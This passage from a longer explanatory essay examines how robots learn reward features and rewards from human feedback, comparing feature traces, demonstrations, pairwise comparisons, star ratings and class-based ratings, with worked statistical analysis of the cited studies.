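$$L = L_{\text{ord}} + \lambda L_{\text{equal}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the equal pairs count.

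A few traces produce many pairs. In the experiments by Bobu and colleagues, a trace had 31 states on average. A trace of that length contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten contain 4,650. The ten starts form 45 equal pairs and the ten ends form another 45, for a total of 90. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing these, the researchers entered each equal pair five times and set $\lambda$ to 10. Each equal pair therefore counts fifty times, and the 90 together count as much as 4,500 ordered pairs.

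### What an expert could teach

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with seven joints. Someone who knew the algorithm taught it six features, including height above the table, the tilt of a coffee cup and closeness to a laptop. The researchers recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest. They compared the learned values with the true formula at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

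Four traces were enough to teach the table and laptop features well. Across all six features, networks trained on traces made much smaller errors than an untrained network (p < 0.0001). The reported test statistic implies that this training accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in error that remained after allowing for differences between features. More traces generally led to smaller errors and more consistent results.

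The hardest feature had high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values in the gap between them. Given the positions of all the joints and objects, 27 numbers in total, the network learned only the feature's general shape. It learned the finer detail as well when the researchers gave it only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects. They also had to choose between positions and orientations as inputs for each feature, because the network picked up accidental correlations when given both. An automatic method chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and a wrong choice made the learned feature worse. Even with the traces, a person or program therefore still had to identify roughly which inputs mattered.

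The researchers next examined whether learned features lead to better rewards. In three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. It learned the missing feature from up to ten traces and that feature's weight from a person's pushes. For comparison, another network with access to the two known features learned the reward from up to ten demonstrations of the whole task. Its training favored rewards under which the demonstrated movements were close to the best possible. The demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces.

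The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Judging by the reported statistic, the choice of method accounted for about 36 per cent of the remaining variation in reward error. The researchers also had the robot plan 100 movements under each learned reward and scored them with the true reward. Traces again did significantly better (p = 0.0001), but the method accounted for only about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in these scores. A more accurate reward improves a movement only when the less accurate one would have led to a worse path.

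These experiments compare traces with demonstrations and with untrained networks, but not with numerical labels, the method that traces were meant to replace. A direct test would have the same people teach the same feature both ways in the same amount of time. Without such a test, the argument that traces are better than labels depends on reasoning about effort and noise.

### Twelve novices with a mouse

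To see whether other people could teach features, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus. Eleven were men, and all 12 had a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm across a screen instead of holding the real one. After an instruction video, a manual and a ten-minute practice session, each person gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

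The novices' features were much closer to the true ones than those of untrained networks (p < 0.0001). The difference between novices and experts was not significant (p = 0.096), but 12 sets of traces per group could easily be too few to detect a real gap. The researchers expected novices to do somewhat worse. They had selected the expert traces to give about the same accuracy as traces on the real arm, so the comparison does not show how well experts would normally do with a mouse.

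Several participants said they knew which traces to give and blamed the mouse for their difficulties. One wrote, "With manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier." Those who did better than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result (p = 0.001). If this holds for more people, a robot could ask its teacher how confident they are that it learned correctly and request more traces when they are unsure.

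The researchers told participants which features to teach and exactly what each one meant. This ensured that everyone taught the same thing, but it left out a large source of disagreement between people. A person at home would first have to work out what bothered them about the robot's movement and at what point it stopped bothering them.

Bobu and colleagues then used the novices' features to learn rewards. When only one feature was missing, these rewards were still clearly better than those learned from demonstrations (p < 0.0001), even though an expert gave the demonstrations on the real arm. An expert also provided the pushes that set the weights, so the novices taught only part of the reward.

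The advantage disappeared when the robot had to learn everything from scratch. Novices taught it the one, two or three features that determined the reward in each task, and it learned how to combine them from an expert's demonstrations. The resulting rewards were not significantly better than those learned from demonstrations alone. Traces had given more accurate rewards in the same three tasks when an expert taught the features on the real arm. Even then, the robot's movements were significantly better only after the researchers left out the single-feature task.

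The formula for feature errors predicts roughly this difference. When one feature was missing, the reward weighted it equally with one the robot already knew exactly, so only half of the reward came from a learned feature. When the robot started from scratch, the whole reward came from learned features. If the features vary independently and have equally large errors, the error makes up twice as large a share of the reward's variation when the robot starts from scratch as when one feature is missing.

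Bobu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the weaker result, because the novices had to draw three-dimensional traces on a flat screen while the demonstrations came from an expert on the real arm. They expect a larger benefit when people can move the arm by hand, which is plausible but not tested in the study. Their results do show that several noisy features together can cancel the benefit of learning features separately.

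### One shaky movement, many wrong pairs

A trace has an advantage over separate labels when neighbouring states are very similar. Suppose 20 states run evenly from a feature value of 1 down to 0, so that neighbours differ by about 0.05. If a person labelled each state with a typical error of 0.125, equivalent to the one and a quarter points estimated for the button-pressing scores, the labels would put neighbours in the wrong order about 38 per cent of the time. People may label distances more accurately than they score movements, but their error would have to be much smaller to order neighbours reliably. To order the states correctly with a trace, the person only has to keep the hand moving away from the laptop.

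The person has taught the robot less than the number of pairs suggests. A trace of 20 states gives 190 pairs, but 19 comparisons between neighbours determine the order, and the other 171 pairs follow from them. These extra pairs still help when the person's hand trembles. If two neighbouring states are swapped, only one of the 190 pairs is wrong, and the pairs that link those two states to the rest of the trace remain correct.

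A badly placed start does more damage. Suppose the person means to start above the middle of the laptop but starts 8 centimetres to the left, then moves the hand across the middle and stops 30 centimetres to the right. The software records a state every 2 centimetres, which again gives 20 states, but the feature rises for the first four steps before it falls. Sixteen of the 190 pairs are therefore in the wrong order, and each ranks a state on the left above one nearer the middle. The software also assumes that this start has the highest possible value and pairs it with the starts of the nine other traces.

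If the person misunderstands the instructions and gives one of ten traces backwards, 10 per cent of the ordered pairs are wrong. The milder label-flipping tests had the same proportion of errors, but those were scattered at random over many states, among correct answers. The wrong pairs from a reversed trace all concern one direction from the laptop, where there may be no other trace to offset them.

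More traces help if they cover the same area independently. They help less if the person makes the same mistake each time, for example because the screen or their seat makes the middle of the laptop look further left than it is. A designer judging how reliable a learned feature is should therefore count traces rather than pairs. It would also be sensible to test the feature on whole traces held back from training, because pairs from the same trace are too closely related to check one another.

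### The right order with the wrong spacing

Ordered pairs say which of two states has the higher feature value, but not by how much. Consider a trace with only three recorded states, and suppose the network has already settled on 1 for the start and 0 for the end. If the middle state has the value $m$, the ordering loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(1-m)}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)$$

This is smallest at $m = 0.5$, whether the true value is 0.9 or 0.1. In longer traces, the spacing depends on where the recorded states lie, how smooth the network is and what other traces pass nearby. The teacher's speed can also matter. If the software records states at regular time intervals, someone who lingers at 25 centimetres produces many states there, and each pair pushes the network to separate their values.

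The features in the robot experiments suited the method well because all of them except the tilt of the cup decrease linearly with some distance until they reach zero. A hand that moves steadily away from a laptop passes through evenly spaced values, so a network that spaces the values evenly will be about right.

A person's concern may not fall evenly with distance. Suppose they worry a lot when the cup is directly above the laptop but very little once it is 10 centimetres away, so that the true feature value is 0.2 at 10 centimetres and 0 at 30. A straight line gives 0.67 at 10 centimetres. With a weight of −3, moving from 10 to 30 centimetres is truly worth 0.6 points, but the robot scores it at 2. If the robot can only gain that distance by tipping the cup fully, which loses 1 point, it will spill the coffee even though the laptop was already safe enough.

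The error is easier to repair than an error in the feature's order. A designer can let the reward model apply a curve to the feature that turns the learned 0.67 into 0.2 and keeps the order. Learning one curve takes much less data than learning a feature from joint positions. But the robot then needs some other feedback to learn how steep the curve should be.

### When no path leads steadily down

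A person can't trace some features from the highest value to the lowest. In the feature with two objects, the gap between them has a medium value, so a trace that starts there cannot start at the highest value. Bobu and colleagues let the person state where on the scale such a trace begins or ends. The person gave a rating from 0 to 10 in the first version of the method and a percentage in the later version.

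If a trace starts at 30 per cent, its start should be below the highest value by 70 per cent of the feature's range. The software adds this 70 per cent to the start's predicted value before comparing the start with those of other traces. Before comparing ends, it subtracts each end's stated percentage from its predicted value. The defaults, 100 per cent for a start and 0 per cent for an end, leave both values unchanged.

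These percentages are numerical labels and have all the usual problems of such labels, but the method needs far fewer of them. Ten traces of 20 states require at most 20 percentages, while regression on the same states would require 200 labels. However, each percentage has a lot of influence. If a person enters 50 for a start that should be 70, the mistake affects nine equal pairs, each of which counts fifty times. The ordered pairs within the trace can't be used to detect the mistake, because they fit a start of 0.5 as well as one of 0.7.

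A person who enters no percentages still conveys quantities through the length of the traces. One of the six features, meant to keep the robot away from a person, reached zero at 30 centimetres to the person's side and 90 centimetres in front. To teach it, someone has to make the front traces about three times as long as the side ones. If they stop the front traces at 60 centimetres, the robot learns a value of 0 there, where the true value is 0.33. Showing a distance by hand may well be easier than stating a number, but a person can still get it wrong.

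Other properties are difficult to show by moving a robot's arm. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which may be too abstract for people to know how to trace, and strict limits, where the value jumps instead of falling gradually. In the variant of the laptop task with open and closed cups, moving the arm also can't show that a lid removes the danger.

People can also teach features by judging similarity, as in SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning), a method Bobu describes on her website. A similarity judgement doesn't require a path from high to low, so in principle it could cover the case of the two cups. But it doesn't show which property the person had in mind. Someone might call two movements similar because both keep clear of the laptop, and later call two others similar because the arm moves at the same speed. Together, these answers could teach the robot a feature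 that mixes distance with speed, even though neither contains a wrong number.

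## Do comparisons teach a robot better than ratings?

People can use comparisons to teach a robot whole movements as well as features. For movements, the robot makes two attempts and the person picks the better one. Metz and colleagues note that researchers widely use comparisons because they assume people find them easier to give than absolute scores. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, tested both kinds of feedback with a physical robot and teachers who had little experience with robots.

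### Stars or choices in a game of cup-and-ball

Thirty people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to play cup-and-ball. Pepper held a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string and had to swing the ball up into the cup. Every session started from the same unsuccessful attempt, which an experimenter had recorded by guiding the robot's arm. The learning software then varied 50 numbers that described the arm's path.

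The researchers randomly divided the participants into raters and comparers. The raters gave each attempt one to five stars. After every ten attempts, the software calculated a new average movement, in which the better-rated attempts counted more. The comparers watched two attempts and chose the better one, which became the starting point for the next pair. A session ended after 80 attempts or after five hits in a row.

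The robot needed an average of 18.9 attempts to first get the ball into the cup when people taught it with comparisons, and 36 when they taught it with ratings (p < 0.01). Hits made up 30 per cent of attempts with comparisons and 18 per cent with ratings (p < 0.05). With 15 people in each group, the reported rank statistic implies that a randomly chosen person giving comparisons got a first hit sooner than a randomly chosen person giving ratings about 83 per cent of the time. The time to the first hit and the share of hits are related, however, because the session ended after five hits in a row, so a robot that learned early also had a higher share of hits.

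The participants' impressions did not reflect this difference. The groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment, workload, or ratings of the system's usability and the robot's competence. The raters even judged the robot's success slightly higher than the other group did, at 4.18 out of 5 against 3.73 (p = 0.14). With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in experience, but a designer who only asked people how the teaching went would probably not have discovered which method worked better.

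### A camera in place of the teacher

The two groups also used different learning algorithms, so the comparers might have succeeded because their algorithm was better. To check this, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with two webcams that measured how far the ball was from the cup as it fell past the rim. They ran each algorithm 30 times. The rating algorithm received the measured distances, while the comparison algorithm received only which of two attempts had come closer.

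| Teacher | Feedback | First hit (attempt) | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Stars | 36.0 | 0.18 |
| People | Choices | 18.9 | 0.30 |
| Camera | Distances | 24.1 | 0.25 |
| Camera | Choices | 27.9 | 0.19 |

With the camera, the rating algorithm had the higher share of hits (p < 0.05), and the two algorithms' first hits did not differ significantly (p = 0.94). If the comparison algorithm were simply better, it should have won here too, so Hindemith and colleagues attribute its success in the first experiment to the human feedback. They did not test the reversal statistically, but their averages and standard deviations suggest that it was not due to chance. The comparison algorithm's advantage in the share of hits changed by 0.18 between the experiments, with a standard error of about 0.06.

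The reversal still doesn't prove that people's star ratings are noisier than their choices, because the camera supplied exact distances while raters had only five values. If a rater gives one star to all ten attempts in a batch, the software cannot use those ratings to identify which attempt came closest. Rounding the camera's distances to five levels would have separated the effect of the coarse scale from that of human error.

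With the same algorithm, comparisons by people also led to a higher share of hits than comparisons by the camera (0.30 against 0.19). People may have noticed more than the distance at the rim, since two said they also considered the ball's momentum. Conditions may also have differed between the two experiments. Steadier judgement is an unlikely explanation, because the camera's choices should have contained little random error.

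The algorithms also responded at different speeds. A rater's robot had updated its average movement three times by the 36th attempt, while a comparer's robot had updated nine times by the 19th. The raters didn't know that the software waited for ten ratings before updating, and one complained that the robot had not changed its movement after strict ratings. The researchers had matched how quickly the algorithms narrowed their search, but could not make them equally easy to understand.

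In interviews, several raters said they first gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but later only when it went in. None of the people making comparisons reported changing strategy. A change in a rater's standard is most harmful partway through a batch, because a near miss rated before the change then counts as much as a hit rated after it.

The paper's text puts the number of raters who changed strategy at ten, but a table puts it at six of 15. The individual answers fit the lower number better, since five raters described becoming stricter and a sixth said only that they had rated spontaneously at first. The paper also reports a χ² value of 15.52 for the difference between the groups, but the counts in the table give 7.1. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the groups probably differed, though perhaps by less than the text suggests.

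People who compared attempts also replayed them more often. Looking more carefully may explain part of their success, although the number of replays did not correlate significantly with results.

### Turning choices into a scale

A single choice doesn't show how much better one movement is than another, but many choices can. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed in 1927 to measure psychological values in this way. In the simplest version of his model, a movement's apparent quality is its true quality plus a normally distributed error, and the person picks the movement that appears better. If the error in the apparent difference has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the probability of choosing movement A over movement B is

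$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the true qualities, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. Two equally good movements each win half the time. A movement better by $\tau$ wins 84 per cent of the time, and one better by $2\tau$ wins 98 per cent.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_A-q_B)/s}}$$

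With the noise parameter $s$ set to 1, the Bradley-Terry model is the softmax that Bobu and colleagues used for pairs of states in a feature trace. For small gaps, it gives nearly the same probabilities as Thurstone's model if $\tau$ is 1.6 times $s$. For a gap of $6s$, however, the probability of a wrong choice is about 1 in 400 under the Bradley-Terry model and about 1 in 12,000 under Thurstone's. Clicking the wrong button on an easy pair therefore distorts a Thurstone fit more.

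Both models infer the size of a gap from the person's inconsistency. If someone always prefers a wide detour around a laptop to a close pass, the choices fit any sufficiently large gap. Thurstone's *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes the ideal case as one observer judging every pair several hundred times. A robot's teacher usually judges each pair once, so the reward model has to combine choices about different pairs and assume that all the choices are equally noisy. When some pairs are easier to compare than others, this assumption distorts the scale. A gap of 0.5 points with an error of 0.25 produces the same 98 per cent agreement as a gap of 2 points with an error of 1.

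These distortions matter for algorithms that add up rewards along a route. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) identifies a related problem in language models, where some training methods try to use the strength of people's preferences but take it from a reward model trained only on choices. The paper proposes asking people what they would be willing to pay, but acknowledges that annotators often do not know how to quantify success.

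### How accurate must a comparison be?

Suppose a person rates two movements that are almost equally good. If the errors in the two ratings are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between the ratings has a variance of $2\sigma^2$.

To find the corresponding figure for comparisons, suppose the person compares the movements $n$ times. Near a tie, the share of choices for A has a variance of about $1/(4n)$. According to Thurstone's model, the probability of choosing A rises by $1/(\tau\sqrt{2\pi})$ for each point of true difference. Dividing the variance by the square of this slope gives the variance of the estimated gap:

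$$\frac{1/(4n)}{1/(2\pi\tau^2)} = \frac{\pi\tau^2}{2n}$$

One comparison therefore counts as a measurement with a variance of $\pi\tau^2/2$. It is more informative than two ratings if

$$\frac{\pi\tau^2}{2} < 2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \tau < \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

If the person judged each movement separately and then reported only which one seemed better, $\tau$ would be $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $1.41\sigma$. The variance for one comparison would then be 57 per cent higher than for the two ratings, because the person would have made the same judgements without reporting the numbers. To make up for this loss, comparing has to reduce the error in the judgement by at least a fifth.

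It can do so when the same error affects both movements. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels next to points, gives the variance of the difference with a term for this correlation. With equal errors, it becomes

$$\tau^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The correlation $\rho$ must exceed about 0.36 to bring $\tau$ below $1.13\sigma$. This could happen if where the person sits makes every path look slightly closer to the laptop than it is. The person may then misjudge both distances by the same amount when seeing the paths together, and still choose correctly.

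A person's general strictness doesn't affect a comparison, and neither does any drift in their standards before they judge the pair. An uneven scale doesn't matter either, as long as it never places a better movement below a worse one. But subtracting two ratings given in quick succession also removes a constant offset. For strictness and earlier drift, comparisons therefore have an advantage only over software that treats ratings from different people or different days as if they were on the same scale.

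A comparison does not remove differences in feedback strategy or errors that affect the two movements differently, such as a habit of favouring the second attempt or of marking down paths on the far side of the desk.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour. For some pairs, most of them preferred the segment with the lower programmed reward, even though the screen showed both segments' total rewards. The higher-scoring segment could look clumsy or indirect. More comparisons would only have confirmed this preference, which is an error only if the robot should maximise the programmed reward.

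The limit of $1.13\sigma$ assumes that each rating is used only to measure the gap within its own pair. If the person keeps to one scale, the software can also compare each rating with all the others. The limit then drops to $0.80\sigma$ for a linear reward model that learns from many different movements. The limits are higher if we count answers instead of movements, because a comparison covers two movements with one answer.

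| What both methods have in common | Ratings usable only within a pair | All ratings on one scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of movements watched | 1.13σ | 0.80σ |
| Same number of answers given | 1.60σ | 1.13σ |

People usually spend longer watching a robot than clicking to give feedback, so the upper row is generally more relevant. Drift then moves the designer a measurable distance from the right-hand column towards the left, where comparisons beat ratings more easily.

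Ratings provide more information than comparisons when the gap between two movements is large. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 1.25 points, comparing provides more information only when the gap is smaller than about 1 point. At a gap of 2.5 points, the person picks the better movement 98 per cent of the time, and one comparison estimates the gap with a variance of 11.9, against 3.1 for two ratings. Almost every answer would be the same if the gap were 4 points, so comparisons barely distinguish the two gaps. This doesn't matter when the robot only has to choose between the two movements, but it does when the robot has to weigh the gap against another feature.

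### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people's comparisons are accurate enough. They gave 100 Mechanical Turk workers each of seven tasks, such as estimating people's ages from photographs. A random group of workers entered numbers, and the others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

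*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a longer analysis with different figures for several tasks. The table uses these later figures for the five tasks with known answers. Its last column only roughly estimates $\tau$ from the two error rates, because it treats all pairs in a task as equally far apart.

| Task | Wrong direct choices | Wrong choices derived from numbers | Implied τ |
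|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 0.87σ |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 0.93σ |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 1.13σ |
| Age in photographs | 13% | 17% | 1.20σ |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 1.25σ |

Direct choices were more accurate in all five tasks, and every estimate of $\tau$ is below $1.41\sigma$, so people evidently do more than judge two items separately and report the larger. But only the estimates for the circles and the piano notes are clearly below the limit of $1.13\sigma$, and none is below $0.80\sigma$. A lower error rate per choice is therefore not enough to make comparisons more informative. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) cites Shah and colleagues for the claim that comparisons generally have a lower measurement error than ratings, which is easy to misread as meaning that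 comparisons are more informative.

The other two tasks had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. When comparing advertising taglines, workers disagreed slightly more often in direct choices (44 per cent) than in choices derived from their scores (42 per cent). When judging the relevance of search results, they disagreed less often in direct choices (31 per cent) than in derived ones (35 per cent). Some of this disagreement must reflect real differences in taste. Judging whether a robot moves well may be more like these tasks than like measuring circles.

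The figures for distances between cities need caution. In the 2014 paper, 46 per cent of the choices derived from numbers were wrong, which would make distances the strongest case for comparing. With the later figure of 20 per cent, they are the weakest of the five. Both papers report that the pooled numbers of five workers ranked the distances almost at random, with a Kendall's tau of 0.085. This measure is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so an error rate of 20 per cent would normally correspond to a tau of about 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 0.085.

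Pooling five workers' answers gave mixed results in the other two tasks analysed. For piano notes, comparisons had a smaller squared error than numerical answers (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, numerical answers had a slightly smaller error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons ranked the texts more accurately.

Comparing was also faster. The median worker took 31 seconds to compare the photographs by age and 70 seconds to enter the ages. However, if each photograph appeared in only one pair, workers making comparisons gave half as many answers, which would account for most of the difference in time.

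### Does more data change the answer?

Shah and colleagues also proved that the choice between the two methods does not depend on the amount of data. Suppose people give $n$ answers about $d$ items, spread evenly, and $n$ is large. With scores, the average squared error per item is $d\sigma^2/n$. With comparisons, the worst-case error of the best possible method lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\tau^2}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\tau^2}{n}$$

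The factor $\kappa$ is at most 1/4 and depends on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise. Both methods improve in proportion to the number of answers, $n$, so if comparisons are better with 1,000 answers, they are also better with 10,000.

Shah and colleagues leave open exactly where the advantage switches between comparisons and ratings. Even in the most favourable case, the theorem's two bounds differ by a factor of 400,000, and they guarantee an advantage for comparisons only if $\tau$ is below about $0.11\sigma$. The researchers recommend a small pilot of both methods on items whose true values are known, which would let a robot designer measure the two errors before collecting the rest of the feedback.

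The designer also has to decide which movements to pair. If a person compares each movement only with the next, the estimated gap between the first and the twentieth is the sum of 19 uncertain gaps. Shah and colleagues prove that, for $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the total squared error of such a chain grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$. The error grows as $d^2/n$ when people compare all pairs equally often or compare every item with one common reference. Doubling the number of movements without adding comparisons therefore makes the error about four times as large with either of these designs, but at least eight times as large with a chain. In their experiments on Mechanical Turk, chains generally gave the worst estimates and comparing all pairs gave the best.

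### When nobody knows the raters' scales

When several people rate a robot and nobody knows how their scales relate, their scores can still hold useful information beyond the order of each person's scores. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* for the case where each person's scores rise with the true quality, however unevenly. Their result contradicts the common view that only the order is worth keeping, which makes comparisons seem safest.

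Suppose two people each score one of two robot paths, and chance decides who sees which. The generous person would give the better path a 9 and the worse one an 8. The strict person would give them a 4 and a 2. If the generous person sees the better path, it gets a 9 and the worse path gets a 2. If the strict person sees the better path, it gets a 4 and the worse path gets an 8. The path with the higher score is therefore the better one half the time. Because each person scores only one path, their scores can't show which path either of them prefers.

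The size of the gap does help. The scores differ by 7 points when the higher one belongs to the better path and by only 4 when it belongs to the worse one. This is no accident of the example. The 7 points minus the 4 points equal the sum of the extra points that each person would give the better path, which is always positive. Wang and Shah therefore choose the path with the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores $y_1$ and $y_2$:

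$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2}, \qquad\text{for example with}\quad w(x)=\frac{x}{1+x}$$

In the example, the rule chooses correctly 94 per cent of the time after the scores 9 and 2, and 10 per cent after 4 and 8, for an average of 51.9 per cent. The gain over guessing is tiny, but the theorem guarantees some gain for every pair of increasing scales.

The rule has to include randomness, because no fixed rule can guarantee a better result than guessing in this situation. If different people score the two paths, the usual fixed rules of comparing mean or median scores can't guarantee a better result either, however many raters there are. Pairing up the scores, applying the randomised rule to each pair and taking a majority vote does guarantee one.

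Wang and Shah extend the result to people who each score two items from a longer list. If every possible ranking of the list is equally likely beforehand, a method that uses the scores is more likely to recover the whole ranking than any method that uses only their order.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy when the raters' scales agree. Choosing the higher score would then always be right, but in a simulation the randomised rule's error was only about 25 per cent lower than that of guessing. It was about 9 per cent lower when one rater added a constant to every score.

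The theorem shows that scores contain more information than the order derived from them. It doesn't show that asking for scores is better than asking for comparisons, because people may judge more accurately when they compare. Wang and Shah exclude quick online tasks because the scores people give there may contradict their own rankings, and rankings are often faster to give. The theorem also requires all raters to agree on which item is better. The people who gave partial credit differently in the card game Set would not meet this condition, whatever scales they used.

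### Ratings of 800 translations

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) provides some of the strongest evidence for ratings, although it studies machine translation rather than robotics. The study used 400 German sentences, each with two English translations. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better translation of each sentence or stated no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice.

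The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They also standardised each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation.

| Agreement (α) | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| With one's own earlier answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

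Standardised ratings produced the most agreement between people, but people agreed with themselves more when they compared. The paper's summary calls standardised ratings the most reliable, which is true only of agreement between people. The difference in self-agreement was not significant (p = 0.16), but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.26, so comparisons could have a considerable advantage. The researchers also calculated α with one formula for ratings and another for comparisons, which makes small differences between the columns hard to interpret.

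Whether ratings or comparisons produced more agreement depended on how the researchers removed unreliable data. When they kept only the most self-consistent people, agreement rose to 0.51 among eight people who gave ratings and 0.39 among five who made comparisons. When they instead removed the translations that people disagreed about most, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for ratings (0.32).

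Participants in this study gave comparing translations an average score of 5.69 and rating them 4.8, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) goes further than these data when it cites the study as showing that comparisons are not easier to judge in translation. People rating translations struggled to weigh different kinds of mistakes against each other, while people comparing them struggled when the translations were similar or equally bad. People who taught Pepper through comparisons also complained that some movements were too alike.

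Ratings had a clearer advantage when Kreutzer and colleagues trained reward models on the feedback. They compared each model's predictions with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a reference version. The rank correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons (more negative is better). Training a translation system with the ratings model raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 27.0 to 28.1. Using the comparisons model instead raised it to 27.8.

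Human reliability explains little of this advantage. The researchers repeated the training with automatic scores in place of human feedback and found nearly the same gap, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.13 and BLEU scores of 28.2 and 27.8. The result of the cup-and-ball study reversed without human feedback, but this one stayed the same, which suggests that the ratings did better because of the information they contained and the way the models used it.

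The test itself favoured ratings because it ranked translations of different sentences against each other, while the comparers had only seen two translations of the same sentence. A robot that learns from comparisons can have the same gap in its knowledge. If both of its attempts carry an open cup of coffee over the laptop, the person can still choose the smoother one, and the robot does not learn that both were unacceptable, as it would have from two low ratings.

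Designers can use both ratings and comparisons. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) combines the two in one statistical model, which estimates the image quality values that best explain both. The model fits the conversion between ratings and quality separately for each dataset, because rating scales and rating errors vary between experiments. A robot could similarly use ratings to learn which movements are acceptable, and comparisons to rank those that are nearly equal.

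## Can ratings and sliders be used without trusting their exact values?

A robot can treat a person's scores as ordered classes, such as bad, neutral and good, and ignore the distances between the numbers. A slider instead lets the person compare two movements and indicate roughly how much better one is than the other.

### What one wrong score does

Suppose a robot arm carrying coffee passes a laptop at distances of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 centimetres, and the person means to score these movements 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Exact regression fits a straight line to the scores and learns that each extra 5 centimetres is worth 2 points. A class-based method might treat scores of 0 to 3 as bad, 4 to 6 as neutral and 7 to 10 as good. These classes put eight of the ten pairs of movements in order and leave two tied.

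| What the person enters | Regression: points per 5 cm | Classes: pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 2.0 | 0 |
| 7 instead of 9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 6 instead of 7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2 instead of 7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 instead of 9 | 0.6 | 2 |

Every slip changes the regression weight. The two small slips don't change the classes, and a large slip has the same effect on them whether it ends at 2 or at 0. When the person enters 2 instead of 7, the movement at 20 centimetres ranks below the one at 15, but six other pairs still show that more distance is better. A reward model that can only rise or fall steadily with distance will therefore learn the right direction. A neural network that can give each distance its own value can reproduce the mistake under either method, unless other ratings contradict it.

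The drawback is that the robot can't learn from the classes that 5 centimetres are worth 2 points. To learn how much distance to give up for a more level cup, it needs movements that differ in both distance and tilt and fall into different classes.

### Boundaries from the person's own counts

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model on such classes. The model predicts a reward for every step of a movement and adds these up to a predicted return $\hat R$, with later steps counting slightly less. The software then rescales the returns of all rated movements to the range from 0 to 1:

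$$\tilde R = \frac{\hat R - \hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max} - \hat R_{\min}}$$

Next, it divides this range into classes with boundaries $B_0 = 0, B_1, \dots, B_n = 1$, placed so that each class contains as many predicted returns as the person assigned movements to that class. If someone called two of ten movements good, the boundary for "good" lies between the second and third highest predicted returns. A strict person and a generous person who rank the movements identically can therefore teach the same reward, as long as the software handles each person's ratings separately.

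The probability that the person chooses class $i$ is

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

Training minimises the sum of $-\log Q_c$ over all rated movements, where $c$ is the class the person chose. The setting $k$ determines how reliable the labels are assumed to be. With two classes and a boundary at 0.5, the movement with the highest prediction has a 62 per cent chance of being called good if $k$ is 1, and 99 per cent if $k$ is 10. If the person calls this movement bad, the label adds 0.97 to the loss in the first case and 5.0 in the second, so a single contradictory label has much more influence when $k$ is high.

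A wrong label also shifts the boundaries. In the laptop example, suppose the rescaled predictions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With correct scores, the boundaries are 0.375 and 0.625. If the person enters 2 instead of 7, three movements are labelled bad, one neutral and one good, and the boundaries move to 0.625 and 0.875. The prediction for the movement at 15 centimetres, 0.5, now falls in the bad range, so its correct label, "neutral", looks like a mistake too.

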